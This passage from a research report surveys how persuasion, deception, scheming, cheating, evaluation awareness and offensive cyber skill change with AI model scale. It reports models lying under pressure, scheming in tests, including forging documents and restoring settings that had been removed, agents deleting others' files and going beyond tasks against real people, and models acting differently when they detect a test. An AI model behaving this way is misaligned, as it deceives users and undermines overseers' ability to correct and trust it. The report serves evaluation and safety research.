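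Telling a model to use facts also made its claims less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. A participant would therefore have read roughly 16 accurate claims instead of at most about 8, but also roughly 10 inaccurate claims instead of at most about 2.

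The researchers also looked for the combinations of model, strategy and training that persuaded people most. Conversations using these combinations moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained about seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in the average conversation.

The link could exist because false claims persuade people better than true ones, or because false claims are a by-product of making so many claims. The UK AI Security Institute suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model trying to fit in more facts may run out of reliable ones.

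The evidence favours the by-product explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama to use fabricated information, which made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. But across all the study's conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

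Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study of human experts supports the same conclusion. They found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also seemed unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

False claims therefore do not seem to help a model persuade, but they do not hurt it either. Training that rewards only persuasion does little to encourage accuracy, much as tests that score only correct answers do little to encourage a model to admit ignorance. The resulting errors serve no goal, but they reach people as part of a deliberate attempt to influence them. Errors and strategic capability can thus increase together, even though larger models and more accurate models were both more persuasive when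 post-training was identical.

### From opinions to actions

The trends with scale concern people's opinions, which may not predict what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models encourage 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral conversation, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

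The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, though with so few combinations the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5. The difference is clearer when comparing strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Persuasion mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did.

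The gain of 1.59 points for ten times the compute is therefore not a forecast of signatures, donations or votes.

Models can also persuade people to give money. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence. However, the canvassers had to type, which is not how they usually work, and the stakes were small.

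### Outside paid experiments

None of these studies took place in a real campaign. Researchers paid the participants, who were mostly British or American. Many continued well beyond the minimum of two turns, which suggests they found the conversations interesting, but people who come across a political chatbot by chance may leave at once. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations. The number of people these conversations reach may limit their influence more than the models' skill does, and the experiments can't measure that number.

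The effects also fade. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 study again after five to ten months, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they found no remaining effect on a new decision to donate. Participants in these studies had at most a few conversations on any one issue, so it is still unclear whether talking to a persuasive model regularly would maintain or strengthen the effect.

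## Deception in evaluations

Many of the false claims in the persuasion experiments were probably errors. A model deceives only if it has the relevant fact and misrepresents it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true.

Under this definition, whether a statement is honest doesn't depend on whether it is true. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a company made a loss last year. If it reports a loss, it is mistaken but honest. If a prompt pushes it to reassure investors and it reports a profit, it has lied, even though the statement is true.

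"Belief" here means only the answer a model gives consistently when nothing rewards a false one. Researchers establish that a model had access to a fact by asking it the question without pressure, putting the fact in the prompt, or asking an easier question that depends on the same fact. With each method, they can mistake some errors for lies.

A test may measure how often a model tries to deceive or how well it does so, and a count of successful deceptions mixes the two. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) measured them separately. One model played a restaurant consultant and another played a tourist who wanted authentic food. The consultant earned a 20% commission for recommending a more commercial restaurant. With no instruction to deceive, Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 85% of conversations when the tourist trusted it fully and both could see their past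 consultations. GPT-4o rarely schemed but nearly always succeeded when it did.

### Rising skill

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) tested ten models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in simple situations that called for a lie. In one, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive item. The prompt tells the model that it wants to prevent the theft and asks which room it would point out. In another, the model can put a misleading label on a box.

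GPT-4 chose the deceptive option in 98% of the room tasks and 100% of the label tasks, and ChatGPT did so in 90% and 98%. Across these tasks and harder versions in which the burglar expects a trick, GPT-2 XL chose the deceptive option 50% of the time and a late version of GPT-3 chose it 63% of the time. Hagendorff treats both results as chance.

These rates measure skill at deception, because the prompt supplied the goal. ChatGPT tended to refuse the room tasks on the grounds that it would not assist in illegal activities, so Hagendorff told it to begin its answer with "I would".

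*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such cases and concluded that deception abilities "tend to increase with scale". The cause is less certain, because Hagendorff's models differed in data and training as well as size. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still lists all three as possible explanations for the jump. The review also describes a murder game in which GPT-4, playing the killer, avoided being caught more often than smaller models did.

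Later tests are more elaborate. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, tests for scheming. Meinke's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* describes this as covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while hiding one's true capabilities and objectives. In one scenario, a model has access to a company's servers and can overwrite the files of the model that is about to replace it.

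Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025) compares newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each with an older model from the same company. The newer models schemed more on average, whether the prompt only gave them a goal or also told them that nothing else mattered. But the results varied widely, and several of the more capable models schemed significantly less than their predecessors on some tasks.

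Models' methods of deception also became more thorough. An early version of Claude Opus 4 forged a legal commitment and a press release to protect its assigned goal, and wrote a script to restore its preferred settings after it was removed. The plan would probably have failed even in the simulation, because the model had misconfigured part of it.

A model that schemes in any run of an evaluation is able to scheme, but a higher rate of scheming does not show that it is better at it. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, both may be equally able to scheme and differ only in how readily they do it. Apollo Research had hoped that a strongly worded goal would override a model's own tendencies, so that the evaluation would measure only ability, but it no longer thinks so.

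A model's tendency to scheme can change considerably during development. When the prompt gave no goal or gave one without emphasis, the released version of Claude Opus 4 schemed about half as often as an early version, though still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When the prompt gave a strongly worded goal, the two versions' scheming rates did not differ significantly.

Apollo Research also speculates that motivated reasoning in defence of falsehoods will increasingly replace accidental hallucinations. Such a shift would support the claim under test, but Apollo based its speculation on reading transcripts and did not measure a trend.

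### Honesty apart from accuracy

MASK measures models' tendency to lie under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A human-written prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the answer, for instance when drafting a press statement.

Ren and colleagues then ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record the model as having no belief, so it cannot have lied. Otherwise, a second model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares what the tested model stated under pressure with what it believes. Accuracy is the share of examples in which the belief is true, and the honesty score is the share in which the model did not lie.

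Across 27 models, those trained with more compute were generally more accurate but also lied more. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and −1 means they are opposite.

Part of this decline in honesty comes from how the score works. A model that evades the question or has no belief gets the same credit as one that tells the truth, and small models often have no consistent belief to contradict. The Qwen2.5 family's results show this. The last column excludes evasions and missing beliefs by dividing lies by lies plus honest answers.

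| Qwen2.5 parameters | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.8% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 63.7% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 68% |

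The share of examples with a lie more than tripled from the smallest model to the largest, but among clear cases that share rose only from about half to about two thirds. When Ren and colleagues made a similar correction across all the families by excluding examples in which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared under a stricter rule that counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts.

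The trend also reverses within one family. Llama 3.1 lied in 23.5% of examples at 8 billion parameters, 43.5% at 70 billion and 28.0% at 405 billion. Among the leading models of early 2025, the rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, which suggests that developers' training choices matter a lot. Even a short instruction to be honest raised Llama 2's honesty score by 12.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 8.8 points at 13 billion.

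Some of the increase may reflect better instruction-following. One of the six prompt types asks for disinformation, and another asks the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that follows instructions better will lie more in response to these prompts, and those lies serve the prompt writer's goal. MASK is therefore better evidence about misuse than about models that deceive for their own reasons.

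The measurements also contain some error. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, the automated result matched their labels 86.4% of the time. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases.

### Inducements

MASK always applies pressure, so it can't show how much the pressure increases deception. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair contain the same facts, tools and requirements, but one adds an inducement to deceive: a threatened penalty, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. The prompts and tools give the agent the relevant facts, so it should not need to recall them from training. If a tool reports that a file doesn't exist and the agent claims to have downloaded it, that counts as deception.

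Nine commercial models released in 2025 and 2026 worked on three kinds of task. The inducements raised deception by 41.64 percentage points on average.

| Type of task | Neutral version | With an inducement | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% | 41.6 |
| Writing and testing code | 9.7% | 37.3% | 27.6 |
| Long projects with several updates | 31.3% | 87.0% | 55.7 |

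Low deception rates in the neutral version did not reliably predict low rates under inducement. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.1% of neutral long tasks and 99.6% of induced ones.

Xu and colleagues compared these rates with each model's score on a related benchmark, which is a stand-in for scale. Under inducement, the more capable models generally deceived less in tool use but slightly more in coding. In the long tasks, five of the nine models deceived at least 94% of the time, which left little room for the rates to vary with capability.

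With only nine models, a few developers' habits can produce such patterns. The table shows induced rates for a cheaper and a more capable model from two companies.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 28.0% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.0% | 64.4% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 78.4% | 43.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 80.6% | 21.9% | 99.5% |

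In coding, the more capable Claude model deceived more than twice as often as the cheaper one, while the more capable DeepSeek model deceived about half as often as the cheaper DeepSeek model. The two Claude models also belong to different generations, so even comparing them does not isolate the effect of capability.

Another model, Claude Fable 5, judged which responses were deceptive. To check its judgments, 20 volunteers labelled a random sample of 100 cases, with five people per case, and the model agreed with their combined verdict on 97. Allowing only for sampling error, the true agreement rate is between about 92% and 99%. Random errors this infrequent could not produce the main result, a 42-point increase.

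A systematic mistake by the judge could distort the results more. The judge is given the task along with the response, so it may classify an ambiguous report as deceptive if the task contains a motive for deception. Most of its disagreements with the volunteers concerned implied concealment, which it labeled deceptive more often than they did. It might also grade other Claude models differently from their competitors. Spread evenly over nine models and three types of task, the 100 cases provide about four for each combination, far too few to check for this. Small differences between models are therefore less trustworthy than the overall effect.

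Pairing the tasks helps to separate lies from mistakes. An agent that loses track of an update in a long project may misreport it in good faith, but it should do so in both versions of the task. Such lapses could explain part of the 31.3% neutral rate, but much less of the increase under inducement. However, some inducements are close to instructions. In one, a department requires the agent to preserve its original conclusion about an insurance claim without reopening the review. As with MASK, the test may count some compliance as deception.

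### Harmless prompts

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tested 16 models for deception when the prompt gives no reason for it. They gave the models lists of facts about who can contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through the chain. In some lists a link was missing, so the correct answer was no. They then asked about a shorter stretch of the same chain that contained the gap, and treated the answer to this easier question as the model's belief.

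From the answers they calculated two scores:

- The behaviour score is the share of cases in which the model gets the long broken chain wrong but the short one right.
- The intention score is the logarithm of accuracy on complete chains divided by accuracy on broken ones. A model that is right about 95% of complete chains and 50% of broken ones has a ratio of 1.9 and a score of 0.64. A score far from zero in either direction indicates a consistent lean.

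They repeated the questions with the opposite wording ("cannot contact") to cancel out any preference for the words "yes" or "no".

Among the eight open models in the study, which ranged from 8 billion to 685 billion parameters, both scores fell as the number of parameters rose. The trends were weak, with size accounting for about a third of the variation in each score (R² = 0.336 for behaviour and 0.360 for intention). With only eight models, neither trend would be statistically significant (*p* is about 0.13 and 0.12, respectively).

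It is doubtful that these scores measure deception. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is conclusive alone, but argue that two high scores together are strong evidence. However, a model that can follow five links but not forty, and that assumes a path exists whenever it loses track, would be right about long complete chains and short follow-ups but wrong about long broken chains. It would score high on both measures even though it was only guessing and had no goal.

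The scores also generally rose with the length of the chain, as they would if limited ability were the cause. The decline with size may therefore be another case of unintended errors becoming rarer, so it is only weak evidence against a simple rise in deception with scale.

### Cheating

Agents also take shortcuts that the rules forbid. Some of these are deceptive because they make a failure look like a success, as when an agent tampers with its scoring system, but others don't mislead anyone.

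The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

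In December 2026, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Models from the same company could differ greatly, as Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The ranking can't show how cheating changes with scale, because the sizes of the closed models are unpublished, but it is evidence against the idea that the strongest models must cheat most.

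*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend with capability either. In its hacking tests, models had to find a hidden string of characters without leaving a permitted area, and every model sometimes broke the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 475 runs each. Differences this small could be due to chance.

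AISI uses "cheating" without assuming an intention to deceive, and some models may have misunderstood the rules. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the shortcut, which makes it hard to tell whether they were concealing it or had not reflected on it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently from one that can't, and this evaluation awareness could distort any of the curves above. As a hypothetical example, suppose every model deceives in 30% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test.

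| Model | Tests it recognises | Deception in ordinary use | Deception measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 30% | 27% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% | 18% |
| Large | 70% | 30% | 9% |

The measured rate falls by two thirds although behaviour in ordinary use has not changed. The measured rate can also be too high if a model treats an artificial scenario as a game and plays the villain. Ren and colleagues kept stock names such as "John Doe" out of their prompts because such names make a scenario look like a test.

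Apollo Research saw models checking whether its scenarios were plausible. Some noticed that the files supposedly containing another model were far too small, and others noticed impossible dates, so the researchers had to correct both. In fewer than 1% of runs, a model's written reasoning showed it recognising that it was being tested and acting on that knowledge. This is weak reassurance, because OpenAI's models did not show their full reasoning and a model may react to a clue without writing about it.

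An experiment by Xu and colleagues may show a related effect. They gave Claude Opus 5 tasks with one inducement to deceive, then added others. Deception fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with four, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The likely reason is that heavy-handed manipulation is easier to recognize. A test with overly obvious temptations could therefore underestimate how often a model deceives when they are subtle.

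The effect on scaling curves depends on whether evaluation awareness grows with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, concluded that it does, following a power law from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they averaged the model's internal activity for prompts that resembled tests and subtracted the average for prompts that resembled ordinary use. They then measured how well position along the resulting direction separated the two kinds of prompts in a set of 400 others.

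The usual measure of how well test prompts can be told apart from ordinary ones is AUROC, the probability that a random test prompt is ranked as more test-like than a random ordinary prompt. Guessing would give 0.5. Larger models scored further from 0.5.

The evidence for a power law was thin. The fit included five sizes of Gemma 3 but only one or two from each of the other three families. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because of concerns that their training data had included benchmarks. They also kept only the best layer of each model, which favours large models somewhat because they have more layers to choose from.

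*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used a similar method with more model sizes per family and added Qwen back. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model | Internal signal (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
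| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

The internal signal rose and fell in Qwen 2.5 and declined steadily in Gemma 2. The strongest signal, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test questions and found no sign of it, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

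The two studies used different generations of Gemma and Llama, and Manek's largest model had 32 billion parameters, so their results for individual models do not conflict. But Manek's results show that evaluation awareness does not rise smoothly with scale in every model family. Neither study covers the leading commercial models, for which evaluation awareness matters most.

Both also measure whether information about the test is present, not whether a model uses it. In Manek's data, the Qwen model with the strongest internal signal did worst when asked. To correct a deception curve for evaluation awareness, evaluators would therefore have to vary the signs of a test and see whether each model's behaviour changes. They can't work out the correction from a model's size.

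## Offensive cyber skill

Offensive cyber skill is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them to gain access or control that the owner hasn't allowed. It is easier to score than deception, because a model either gets into a system or it doesn't. Evaluators instruct the model to attack and often switch off its safeguards, so the results, like those for persuasion, measure capability rather than propensity. They are also weak evidence of how much the public version could help a criminal.

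### Estimating a time horizon

A percentage score stops being useful once models solve nearly every task. Many researchers therefore report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the time a human expert needs, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR developed the method for software tasks, and others have adapted it to hacking. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators collect tasks that range from very short to very long. Each has a clear test of success, such as finding a hidden string of characters.
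2. They time human experts on the tasks or ask experts to estimate how long each would take.
3. They run a model on every task and record how often it succeeds.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and read off the length at which the chance is 50% or 80%.
5. They repeat this for the leading models of each period, plot the horizons against release date and fit an exponential curve, which gives the doubling time.

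The curve in step 4 is usually the capability formula from the first section, with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. If a model's 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

σ(*a* · log₂(*h*/*t*))

where *a* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 2 hours and *a* is about 0.69. Each doubling of the task's length then halves the odds of success:

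| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This invented model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, so it would be a mistake to compare one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon. The horizon also differs from the time the model spends working, which may be much shorter or longer.

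If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. That factor is about 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months.

### The AI Security Institute's estimates

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' cyber skills with levels of human experience. In 2023, models could complete tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year of experience, and in 2025 they started to complete some tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. Growth in time horizons measures the rate of this progress.

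AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates time horizons from self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. A model's horizon is how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Experts were timed completing over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

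In November 2025, AISI estimated that both the 50% and the 80% horizon were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then performed far above both trends. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

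At 4.7 months per doubling, a horizon of 16 minutes would take about 23 months to reach 8 hours. Mythos Preview came out about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six tasks that take experts 8 hours or more, on every attempt. This comparison slightly exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time. AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark a new, faster trend or a single break from the old one.

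Its tasks can't settle the question, because the longest takes humans 12 hours and a model's time horizon can be measured only if the model starts to fail. There are also only six long tasks, and a model that could solve just 80% of all such tasks would still have a 26% chance of solving six random ones (0.8⁶). Most of the human completion times for these six tasks are also estimates.

AISI could keep measuring time horizons for as long as it did because it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six long tasks every time within the limit, and solved the sixth every time without it. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but the results understate what a well-funded attacker could do. They may also make the trend look slower than it is, since newer models gain the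 most from extra tokens.

The estimated doubling time is fairly stable. Leaving out any one model from before Mythos Preview keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks, which require related skills, imply 4.2 months over the same period. But METR tested models from many of the same companies, so its figure confirms the method more than it adds evidence about different models.

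### Lyptus Research

Lyptus Research, a small Australian non-profit, has made a separate estimate, which grew out of work by its founder, Sean Peters. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes his first attempt, in June 2025, which used five existing benchmarks. He found a doubling time of roughly 5 months and a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models.

Lyptus then ran a larger study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. With 2 million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* notes that both models were above both fitted trends. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were later similarly above trend in AISI's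 data.

| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking since 2019 (Lyptus) | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Hacking, November 2025 estimate (AISI) | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Hacking since 2024 (Lyptus) | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Hacking since late 2024 (AISI) | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Software since late 2024 (METR) | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

In all the estimates for recent years, horizons double in less than half a year, but small differences in doubling time compound. Over two years, horizons grow about 19 times with a doubling time of 5.7 months and about 34 times with one of 4.7 months.

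The horizons differ much more between studies than their growth rates do. Going from 6 minutes in June 2025 to about 3 hours for models released in February 2026 would take five doublings in eight months, but Peters' doubling time implies fewer than two. Most of the difference probably comes from changes in the tasks and testing, so joining horizons from two studies into one trend would be misleading.

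A larger token budget alone can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens for the tasks it had failed, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate. Some of the gain may be luck, because the model retried only the tasks it had failed.

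### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attack involves many connected steps, and a model that can do each one separately may still fail to complete the whole sequence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes testing for this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, is modelled on a company network and has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it.

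Each model gets up to 100 million tokens, forty times the limit for the short tasks. Models generally get further as they use more tokens, and AISI expects many would keep improving with more than 100 million.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. A newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.37). The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

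By the end of 2026, newer models had solved a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
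| GPT-5.6 Sol | No runs | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took the five hours mentioned in Constantin's title. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

Skill may have improved more gradually than a change from no successes to all successes suggests, because a model must get nearly every step right to finish a long chain (see "How far the curves can be compared"). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

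A configuration mistake made Zero Energy easier by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but Thesis9 explains that they effectively started like an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence about taking over a network from the inside than about breaking in. The models also had no internet access, which made the test harder than a real attack in that respect. AISI describes the results as a lower bound.

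No range so far has had human defenders. Zero Energy has automatic security controls but no team watching for intruders and responding to them. That gap matters because skill at avoiding detection may not be improving as fast as the rest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
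|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Between the same two models, performance on Zero Energy rose from no successes to complete success. The change might have been much smaller on a range with active defenders.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, which AISI takes as support for OpenAI's view that the Astra models reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened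 targets from start to finish. "Hardened" has no agreed definition, so both evaluators may be right about the systems they tested.

In an earlier test, described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI gave agents the internet tools that a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of them around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. The episode is evidence about propensity as well as capability, but so few runs can't show whether such behaviour grows with capability or scale.

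### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then develop an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and reached different conclusions about its ability to find flaws and its ability to develop exploits.

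There is strong evidence of a jump in models' ability to develop exploits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one score. On this score, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview and partly because both were close to the maximum score on several benchmarks.

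On a benchmark of long attacks, Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, completed 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have appeared in the model's training text, along with explanations of how they work, or the newer flaws may be harder. Either way, the original score overstates how well the model handles a flaw it hasn't seen.

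noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on another benchmark, ExploitGym, but this probably understates the model's skill. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws it includes allow the required kind of exploit. If OpenAI used the whole set, GPT-6 Astra solved between 61% and 71% of the solvable tasks.

It is much harder to tell how far models have improved at finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work. Organisations that search much harder will find more flaws even with an unchanged model, and the counts don't separate the effect of more searching from that of better models. A fair test would give an older and a newer model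 the same code and budget.

Curl, a heavily inspected program for transferring data, is something closer to a controlled case. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But this case can't be used to rank the models, because there may have been few flaws left to find.

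A security start-up called AISLE also reports that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw after someone has announced it is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't make the small models equal to Mythos Preview. The result does suggest that size matters less for recognising flaws than for building a working exploit. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which saves people time.

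### Models anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matter here because users can remove their safeguards and run them where no company can monitor them. AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model with a similar score and comparing release dates.

| Open model | Short tasks: similar to | The Last Ones: similar to |
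|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

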